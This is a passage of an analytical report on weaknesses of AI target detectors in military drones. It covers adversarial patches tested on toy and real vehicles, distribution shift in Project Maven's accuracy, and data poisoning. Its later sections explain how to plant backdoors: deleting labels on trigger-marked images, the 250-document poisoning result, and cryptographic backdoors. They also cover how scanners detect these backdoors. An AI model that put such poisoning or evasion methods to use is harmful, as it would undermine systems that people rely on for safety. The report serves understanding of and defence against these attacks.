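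They then printed a patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above with and without it. A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance looks the same size as a real truck seen from a drone, so it can stand in for one. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the heights used in the simulation. In all 21, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the patch.

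Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121 for views from almost directly overhead, which is below the bound. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. So the physical test gave no evidence that the printed patch works, but it can't refute the simulation. Three more failures would have excluded 0.121 by the same standard.

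Even the bound of 0.133 is probably too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent and they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one attempt would raise the bound to about 0.35. One attempt outside the 21 succeeded, at the closest range to one of the vehicles, which fits the pattern in the simulation. Shrestha and colleagues also stress that tests on toys photographed indoors and on a driveway can't show what would happen with a full-size vehicle filmed from an aircraft.

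### The case that these attacks are impractical

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US policy research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) considered an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from American cameras, radar and signals interception. They concluded that adversarial attacks are a smaller risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the enemy needs to know too much about the model, the means of attack are impractical, and older ways of hiding things are often cheaper and work better.

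Zhang and colleagues' main evidence on practicality is a test in the Californian desert, which Hartnett and colleagues describe in more detail. A drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m), with printed patches on its roof or beside its route. The patches had worked well digitally, but the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues describe a limited effect at about 100 feet, where models split the Jeep into two objects, and no effect when the drone was much higher. The two accounts may be compatible, since splitting the Jeep into two objects does not hide it.

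Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main reason their patches failed in the desert. In one digital check, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely, and the mismatch in the desert was far greater. They had designed some of the patches on satellite pictures, where a patch covered a square of ground 48 m across, and then printed them on sheets 1.2 m wide. Du and colleagues designed theirs at roughly the right size for the scene, which is probably a big part of why they got a strong effect at 40 m. The RAND test is good evidence that a patch made for one setting fails in another, but weaker evidence that patches would fail for an enemy who can rehearse.

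Zhang and colleagues add two arguments that don't depend on the desert test. They estimate that hiding something from very distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculate that a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames would still expose it about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that each frame is independent. But neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

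The claim about knowledge of the model is harder to reconcile with their own results. They trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time and attacked it with different amounts of information. With the weights, they cut its accuracy to 8%. Without the weights, the training data or the correct design, they still cut it to 18%, which they accept would be enough to disrupt a military operation. The model was simple and they altered files directly, so this doesn't prove that an attacker who lacked that information could succeed outdoors, but it does suggest that not knowing the model is a smaller obstacle than distance and angle.

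Their best support for older methods comes from a test of software that identifies people by voice. The software was right 82% of the time on average. An adversarial change that listeners couldn't notice reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56%. Slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate, which listeners also couldn't notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a bit unfair because the adversarial change was designed to fool transcription software, not voice identification.

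In simulations, small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised it back to 56%. For cameras, the most important sensors here, Hartnett and colleagues think a patch has to beat ordinary camouflage, but they acknowledge that they didn't test camouflage.

According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker who can get into the network will often find it more practical to attack the AI software by ordinary means than to compute an adversarial input. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, treats strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Adversarial patches are among the exceptions because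 they need no access to the network.

### Captured weapons and downloadable models

Du and colleagues describe two ways an enemy might get white-box access to a military system. The detector may come from open-source software, or the enemy may get hold of a copy and reverse-engineer it. Lohn's example of the second is a crashed spy drone. The enemy would still have to get the weights off the damaged computer, past any encryption, and use them before the maker sent out a new version.

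Attackers could also steal a model. A RAND study of advanced AI models lists dozens of ways to attack the security of their weights, from tricking employees to a military takeover.

An enemy might not need the exact weights. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker had the target's training data and knew its design but had to train a stand-in model. The resulting attack cut the target's accuracy to 10%, almost as low as the 8% achieved with the real weights. A downloadable foundation model would give the enemy the design, but not the maker's military pictures. Knowing only the general family of a model helps less. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made for YOLOv2 did poorly against its successor, YOLOv3.

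Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence against model theft. The owner splits the training data, trains several separate models and keeps the spares in reserve, so that a stolen model can be replaced with one the enemy hasn't seen. Each model was weaker because it had less data. Under the same black-box attack, models trained on a third of the data got only 10–12% of pictures right, compared with 18% for one trained on all of it. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only where theft is very likely.

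Capture and open models weaken RAND's point about knowledge, but not its point about distance. Shrestha and colleagues had the weights of one of their four detectors when they designed their patches, but the net effect on it was no more than +0.019. An army that recovered a detector from a wreck would face the same difficulties with angle, height and blur.

These routes are also scenarios rather than reported attacks. Shaza Arif's December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that adversarial attacks could mislead sensors on land, at sea and in the air. Arif says such attacks would complicate the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Iran and Israel if anyone used them, but gives no example from any of the three conflicts.

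### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known wartime example is the use of car tyres on Russian military aircraft. A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows them on the wings and upper body of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Later pictures show them on other types of aircraft, including an Su-34 strike aircraft. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) relayed a report in The Barents Observer of up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

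The pictures show that ground crews put tyres on aircraft, but not why. Russia has given no explanation, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Some observers thought the tyres might give a little physical protection against drones. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued in 2023 that the tyres were most likely meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of a target. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which find their targets this way.

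A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the US military had confirmed the site's explanation. The confirmation came from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, at an event that CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* page dates to 13 September. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was describing how tyres affect models to explain why troops need to be able to update the models, so the remark isn't evidence of what Russian commanders intended. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) was more careful, writing that the tactic "likely" had this aim.

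It is also unclear whether the tyres have saved any aircraft. The War Zone cites no strike that failed because of them. A missile that compares a target with stored images may not contain a learned model, so fooling one would be weak evidence that tyres can fool the drone's detector.

If Moore is right about vision models, the example partly supports RAND's argument and partly weakens it. Nobody needs a model's weights to put tyres on a wing, which supports the view that armies have simpler options than a computed pattern. But it also means that an enemy without the expertise RAND considered such an obstacle can exploit a weakness in a learned detector, even though a person looking at the same picture would still recognise the bomber.

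Russia has used other kinds of visual deception too. Pictures show silhouettes of Tu-95s painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a painted submarine with a fake sail at a naval base. Crews also blacked out large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships. The War Zone thinks the silhouettes were most likely meant to lure weapons away from real targets, and in *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* it interprets the ship paint as an attempt to defeat Storm Shadow's image matching. Both are inferences from the pictures. According to the site, Ukraine had used physical decoys even more than Russia by 2024. RAND's conclusion doesn't cover decoys, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide things, though they note that a flood of false detections could overwhelm the people who check them.

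By then, AI-driven targeting was also starting to appear on the battlefield in Ukraine, and The War Zone expected it to spread to much simpler weapons that armies can use in large numbers. The tyres are weak evidence about how well those weapons cope with deception, since the site's analysis was mainly about cruise missiles. RAND's objection about distance also applies less to them. An attack drone flies towards its target, so a pattern that would be a blur to a surveillance aircraft takes up more and more of the picture, but the drone also gets a better view of the rest of the vehicle. In some of the desert shots the drone swooped towards the Jeep, and Hartnett and colleagues found no frame there either in which a patch worked as intended. The mismatch in scale makes this weak evidence about a patch designed for close range.

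Moore was more concerned about the time it takes to respond. In Moore's example, troops notice the tyres, label new pictures and retrain the model to recognise a bomber with tyres on it. If that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model fails again. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and the software update to take only hours. But those estimates start from when somebody notices the problem, which they say depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. The drone's detector gives no alert when it misses a launcher, so its operators could go on trusting it for months after the enemy had found something to put on the launcher's roof that hides it from the detector.

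## Dependence on data that does not match the war

Tyres on a bomber's wings may cause a vision model to misidentify the aircraft because it looks unlike the bombers in the training pictures. Snow on a truck can have the same effect. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift can make a model fail badly on its first day at war, even if nobody has tried to fool it.

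### How the data and the war can differ

The drone's maker tests the detector by averaging its score over some mix of pictures x and their correct labels y, written P(x, y). That average predicts the detector's performance in war only if the mix in war is roughly the same.

The most obvious difference is in the inputs. For example, a manufacturer may train a drone's detector on images of summer farmland, and the drone may then fly over snow. The rule for labeling trucks is the same, but the distribution of images, P(x), has changed, and few of the training images resemble the new ones.

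How often each kind of object appears can also change. Military vehicles might be one in ten objects in training pictures from exercise grounds, but one in a thousand in the town the drone now watches. The vehicles look the same, so P(x | y) hasn't changed, but P(y) has.

A label can also become wrong even though the object looks the same. When the maker labelled the training pictures, only the enemy drove a certain six-wheeled truck, so its label was "enemy truck". Two years into the war, friendly troops have captured forty of these trucks and use them to carry ammunition. The detector still labels the captured trucks "enemy truck", with the same confidence as before.

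*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a related case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader. Software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If his claim was true, people misinterpreted the presence of a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

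Records kept by people also go out of date. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people. Air Force Times relays a CNN report that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from old intelligence, which did not show the site had become a school. Former officials blamed people, not AI, so the strike is not evidence about learned detectors, but an outdated training label would mislead a detector in much the same way.

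### When targets are rare

A change in frequencies is easy to overlook, because the detector performs exactly as it did in testing. Suppose it finds 95% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of all other objects. Out of 100,000 objects, it would do the following:

| | Exercise ground (10% are targets) | Town (0.1% are targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 9,500 | 95 |
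| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

The general formula for the last row is

share right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Over the town, an analyst has to look at about 22 boxes to find one real vehicle.

To get back to 84%, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.018%, or one object in 5,500. The operators could raise the confidence threshold instead, but the detector would miss more vehicles. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and the drone found 80 of the 100 vehicles, about 71% of its alarms would still be false.

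Maven has given its users many false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, mentions ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, long after the system arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 200 square kilometres would produce 2,000 false detections.

The arithmetic may also reconcile two accounts of Maven's early days, because a detector can recognise 80% of vehicles and still raise mostly false alarms. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% one week into combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong. The accounts cover different places, and neither explains how accuracy was measured.

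Special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), says they also disliked it because it assessed each video frame separately, which made its markings flicker on and off. Some of the sceptics changed their minds after it spotted someone hiding in bushes during a raid whom none of the analysts had seen.

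### Why armies lack the right pictures

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, points out that an air force can't fill gaps in its data on Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles the way a self-driving car company can, by sending out more cars with cameras. The air force may have many pictures of the missiles from overhead and almost none from other angles.

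Even the data a military already owns can be hard to use. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's founders had access to several years of drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and didn't work with current systems. They had to persuade one group after another to let them collect new footage. When they tried to build a submarine detector, they found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

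People must then label the images, and one algorithm might need 10,000 of them. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

The shortage is made worse by the years that may pass between major wars, since the newest combat images often show the previous one. Maven began with footage from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, and its next big test was identifying Russian tanks in Ukraine. Some sights are also rare in peacetime, such as a tank with its turret blown off, which Maven's algorithms couldn't tell from an intact one.

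The enemy also decides much of what the sensor sees. A pedestrian has no reason to hide from a self-driving car, but an army that parks its launchers in the open in peacetime hides them under nets in war. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works well in massive offensives, when targets aren't camouflaged.

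Developers fill some gaps in their data with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. But a synthetic picture of a launcher in snow includes assumptions about how the launcher would look there, and testing on more synthetic pictures won't reveal whether those assumptions are wrong.

Some enemy equipment is easier to photograph. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

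### Reported accuracy

Few figures are public, and most of those about Maven come from Manson's reporting. Bloomberg published the best-known comparison with human performance, which York (2024) relays in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*.

| When | Model and setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Maven in Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Before 2022 | Maven in the Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
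| 2021 | Experimental US Air Force program, new sensor and angle | About 25% right | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
| 2022 | Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| 2024 | Maven identifying tanks | About 60%, and 30% in snow | York |
| 2024 | Soldiers identifying tanks | 84% | York |

The Air Force figure comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, and it was right perhaps 25% of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change caused the low accuracy. Simpson was describing a test, although Air Force Times later described the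 result as accuracy "in real conditions".

Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence scores put its accuracy at 90%. The same weights produce both the label and the confidence score, and ordinary training only fits the score to the training pictures, so it does not necessarily fall when a picture is unfamiliar.

There are reasons to doubt the often-repeated 2024 figures. York applies them to tanks and blames snow for the drop to 30%. Air Force Times, also relying on Bloomberg, applies them to objects in general and puts accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson says that Maven's developers struggled to compare algorithms with people because they had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% may not hold beyond the pictures in that test. The comparison also leaves out speed. In one test on a video feed, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd whom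 Maven found in less than a second.

Model performance fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% against green jungle in the Philippines, and to similar levels in Ukraine. The evidence for a drop between places is stronger than the evidence for any single percentage.

Few of the claims made for 2025 and 2026 measure accuracy in use. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's statement that AI trained on its data helps identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. That figure measures how much the AI contributes, not how often it is right. Fakti's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* reports that the head of a company that trained a model on the same data claims a false-signal rate below 5%. But that rate is from training, and even a true 5% would overwhelm an analyst with false signals wherever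 targets are rare. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which is evidence of speed rather than accuracy. Matviyuk's "less than half" does concern performance at the front, though it is one developer's estimate.

### Retraining on pictures from the front

Maven's recovery in Ukraine is the best evidence that retraining works. The US moved satellites and collected new images, including some of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv. It then had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Maven's scores, which had been 10 to 30%, began to rise, though Manson doesn't say how far. By May 2022, about ten weeks after the invasion, an American army corps was frequently using Maven to help it pass possible targets to Ukraine, up to 267 in a day. Ten weeks is quick for defence procurement, but the Russian columns near Kyiv had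 already withdrawn by then.

Ukraine has since made collecting such data a permanent service. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors record tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Much of the data comes through DELTA, the army's battlefield-tracking system, whose team also built Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The images include tanks in winter and trucks in the dark, conditions likely to be missing from the data used to train detectors elsewhere. A separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

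Ukraine announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could use its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). It announced a partnership with Germany in April, and in August Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs. Up to 12 British companies can train models there in a closed computing environment, and they can't download the raw footage. The data are free, but the companies must license any resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

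In a similar effort, Russia's defence ministry has announced a platform that gives drone developers combat data, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the number is an official claim.

Ukrainian footage would serve the drone's maker much better than footage of summer farmland. It would help most in a war against the same Russian equipment, in similar terrain and with a similar camera, and much less against Chinese ships. Britain plans to use the technology first to protect a defence site from protesters and people gathering intelligence, a setting even less like the battlefield. If that system relies on a detector trained on data from the front line, it will encounter far fewer hostile people and far more harmless ones than there are at the front,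 which is the same problem as in the town.

More pictures won't fix every mismatch. Winter footage should help the detector recognise trucks in snow. If trucks look the same as before but have become more or less common, the operators may do better to adjust the detector's threshold than to retrain it. If trucks the troops have captured look identical to enemy trucks, more pictures won't help the detector tell them apart, so the troops would have to mark their own vehicles or send the analyst their positions.

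Engineers can retrain a system faster by starting from an existing model, because they need fewer new pictures. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that retraining this way changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the original model probably remain.

### Models that keep learning in service

In principle, the drone could update its own weights as it flies, which engineers call continual learning, instead of waiting for new versions. After a week over snow, the detector might have adapted to snow without the maker's help.

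It would need correct labels, however, and the drone's pictures have none. If the detector treats its own confident answers as correct, it will reinforce its mistakes, and Simpson's example shows how confident a wrong answer can be. The analyst's corrections are better labels, but the analyst mostly looks at the boxes the detector draws, so a launcher the detector missed would rarely enter the new training data.

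Learning in service also gives the enemy a way to influence the model. Feldman and colleagues argue that more adaptable classifiers are more open to manipulation, based on work on software that detects network intrusions. The enemy could drive decoys past the drone until its model learned false patterns. This would be a slow form of the deliberate data corruption that can also happen before delivery.

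Approval also becomes harder, because qualification, the formal testing and approval a military system must pass before use, applies to a particular set of weights. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that approval may mean less as a system keeps learning. If a hundred drones each learned from their own flights, the ministry would soon own a hundred different detectors, none of which it had tested. This danger is still largely a prediction. Areej cites recent strikes in Ukraine by drones that apparently had no human control, but says these weapons weren't adapting to battlefield data.

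Freezing the weights on board and retraining on the ground avoids much of this. The drones record what they see, people label a sample that includes pictures without detection boxes, and the maker tests each new version before it goes to the whole fleet. But this process delays updates. Innovation at the Ukrainian front runs in cycles of months, or sometimes weeks, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, so a version that takes longer than that to approve may be out of date when it arrives.

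## Corrupted data and hidden backdoors

Every new version of the drone's detector needs more pictures and labels, many of which come from people the ministry doesn't know. An enemy who gains access to this data before training can poison it to create a weakness in the model, rather than having to search the finished model for one.

### The parts that make a detector

The drone's maker buys or downloads most of what goes into the detector, and different people could tamper with each part.

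| Part | Where the maker gets it | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | A public download, trained largely on web data | People who post or edit web pages, the developer's staff, anyone who uploads a doctored copy |
| Pictures | Satellite companies, websites, the ministry's own drones | Suppliers, intruders on the servers, an enemy who knows when cameras are overhead |
| Labels | A contractor's staff | A bribed or planted labeller |
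| Fine-tuning | The maker's engineers, often on rented computers | Insiders, intruders at the computing company |
| Updates | Recordings from service, new labels, new weights | All of these people, and anyone who can alter data on its way to or from the drone |

Attackers can corrupt training data most easily through the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a common collection of training text. Tampering with labels requires an insider. Souly and colleagues think an enemy could infiltrate a labelling contractor, but they note that researchers have studied this route much less.

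An enemy could also corrupt the training images without breaking into a computer. Suppose an army paints a white bar on every launcher in peacetime. A detector trained on pictures of those launchers may learn to recognize them partly by the bar, and might then miss them if the army paints over the bars when war starts. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, reports a related concern from West Point's Modern War Institute that adversaries may manipulate how their vehicles look in the images used to train target-identification systems.

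### Why a normal test would pass a backdoored model

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so a detector poisoned this way would probably fail its tests and never enter service. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a picture chosen in advance, which is of little use to an army that can't know which picture a drone will take. A backdoor is more useful because it works on any picture that contains the attacker's trigger.

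Let f(x) be the model's output for an ordinary picture x, y(x) the correct answer, and T(x) the same picture with the trigger added. A model has a backdoor if

f(x) = y(x) about as often as in a clean model, and

f(T(x)) = y* for nearly every x,

where y* is the output the attacker has chosen. For the drone, y* could be "no vehicle here".

Suppose a labeller who can also edit the files wants the detector to miss launchers with a white triangle on the roof. The labeller adds the triangle to launchers in 300 pictures and deletes the boxes that mark those launchers. During training, the detector lowers its loss by ignoring launchers with triangles and finding all the others, which a large network can usually learn to do.

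The ministry then tests the detector on 10,000 new pictures, each with one vehicle, and it finds 95% of them. If a white triangle turns up on a roof by chance in one picture in a million, the probability that the test includes even one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If one did turn up, the engineers would see one more miss among about 500 ordinary ones. The test could even favour the backdoor, because if the maker sets aside test pictures from the same poisoned collection, some will show a launcher with a triangle and no box, and the detector will be marked correct for ignoring the launcher.

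Cinà and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a sticker made a backdoored classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives a military example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A classifier that separates soldiers from civilians could learn to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

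A backdoor also avoids some of the problems that made adversarial patches unreliable outdoors. A poisoner can teach the model to respond to a big, plain shape, which would lose less detail to printing and distance than a finely detailed pattern would.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. Large models looked safer by that measure, because even 0.1% of a huge training set is a lot of text to plant. Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

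Researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every size of model, but 100 documents didn't work. For the largest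 model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in whether the attack worked when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to backdoor language models with up to 13 billion weights. ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents posted online can backdoor a model "of any size" goes beyond that result. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether web pages would get past a developer's filters. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text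 slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler one, such as playing down reports about one country's navy, would take more examples.

The figure of 250 is even less informative about closed military data. An attacker can't simply post a document into a ministry's archive of drone video, and would first need an insider or a break-in. The archive is also much smaller, which makes poisoned images easier to find. If 250 of the 10,000 images that Maven might need for one algorithm were poisoned, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have a 92% chance of drawing at least one, but would still have to notice the missing box. Given the study, though, a ministry can't assume that adding more clean images will offset the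 poisoned ones.

### When clean data help the attacker

Clean training data can even make poisoned data effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They fine-tuned the network on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then tested it on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, it classified 9.8% of them as 7.

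They then added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, and the share rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made the mistake on pictures without the patch. When they instead added 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the share fell to 6.2%, so the increase didn't come simply from having more data.

In the poisoned pictures, the shapes 0 to 4 and the patch always appear together, so the network could link either one to the label "7". The clean pictures rule out the shapes, which leaves the patch. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without clean data, so the clean data spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. If a vehicle detector behaved the same way, a labeller who had poisoned only pictures of trucks might also hide launchers.

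The effect was stronger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the instruction for other users, it answered 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael in German, although none of the lists contained a German word. They explain this with a simple formula:

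L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. They chose the constants by hand, so the formula explains the pattern but isn't independent evidence for it.

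The drone's maker might check each contractor's batch by training a trial model on it alone. This check could miss a backdoor that appears only after the maker mixes the batch with good pictures. But Clarke and colleagues made their own poisoned data and used only small models, and the experiment with the number lists relied on both copies starting from the same weights. Nobody has shown the effect in a detector trained on aerial pictures.

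### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a finished model can't always reveal a backdoor, so the ministry can't rely on inspection when checking the data isn't enough. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input very slightly to get the answer it wants from the model. In their example, a bank's loan model approves anyone who alters the last few digits of the amount requested.

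One way to build a backdoor works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The company supplying the model adds a hidden check to it. If the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature, the model switches its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A client who can only try inputs and watch the outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the doctored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that no computer can forge signatures in a reasonable time, as much of internet security also does. It doesn't cover a client who has the weights and can look for the check.

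Their other result does cover that client, who may also have the training data. Here the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and rigs only the random numbers it starts from. The client can't tell the rigged model from an untampered one without solving a problem that cryptographers or computer scientists believe intractable. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The drone's detector is a much deeper network, and the proof doesn't show whether the same trick would work there.

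Both constructions need a dishonest trainer, so a bribed labeller couldn't use them. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave traces a defender could detect. Both constructions are also awkward to use through a camera, because an enemy with paint and a tarpaulin can't set the pixels of a drone's picture as exactly as a customer can set the digits on a loan form. The results seem more worrying for software that reads files, such as a model that screens network traffic.

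A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) favours the defender against an attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned labels. The attacker relies on the training program to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor whose rule the defender could not learn.

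This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker doesn't work through labels. It also helps the ministry less than it seems to, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. The ministry would get its first examples only after launchers with white triangles started to go undetected and somebody noticed.

### Scanning finished models

IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 and spent several years looking for practical ways to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. Government testers trained hundreds of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote scanners to tell them apart. The testers kept the final test models secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

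The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For example, a scanner for vehicle detectors would place a patch on a few clean pictures and adjust it until the detector assigned the wrong class to its boxes. If a small patch did this unusually well, the scanner would flag the model.

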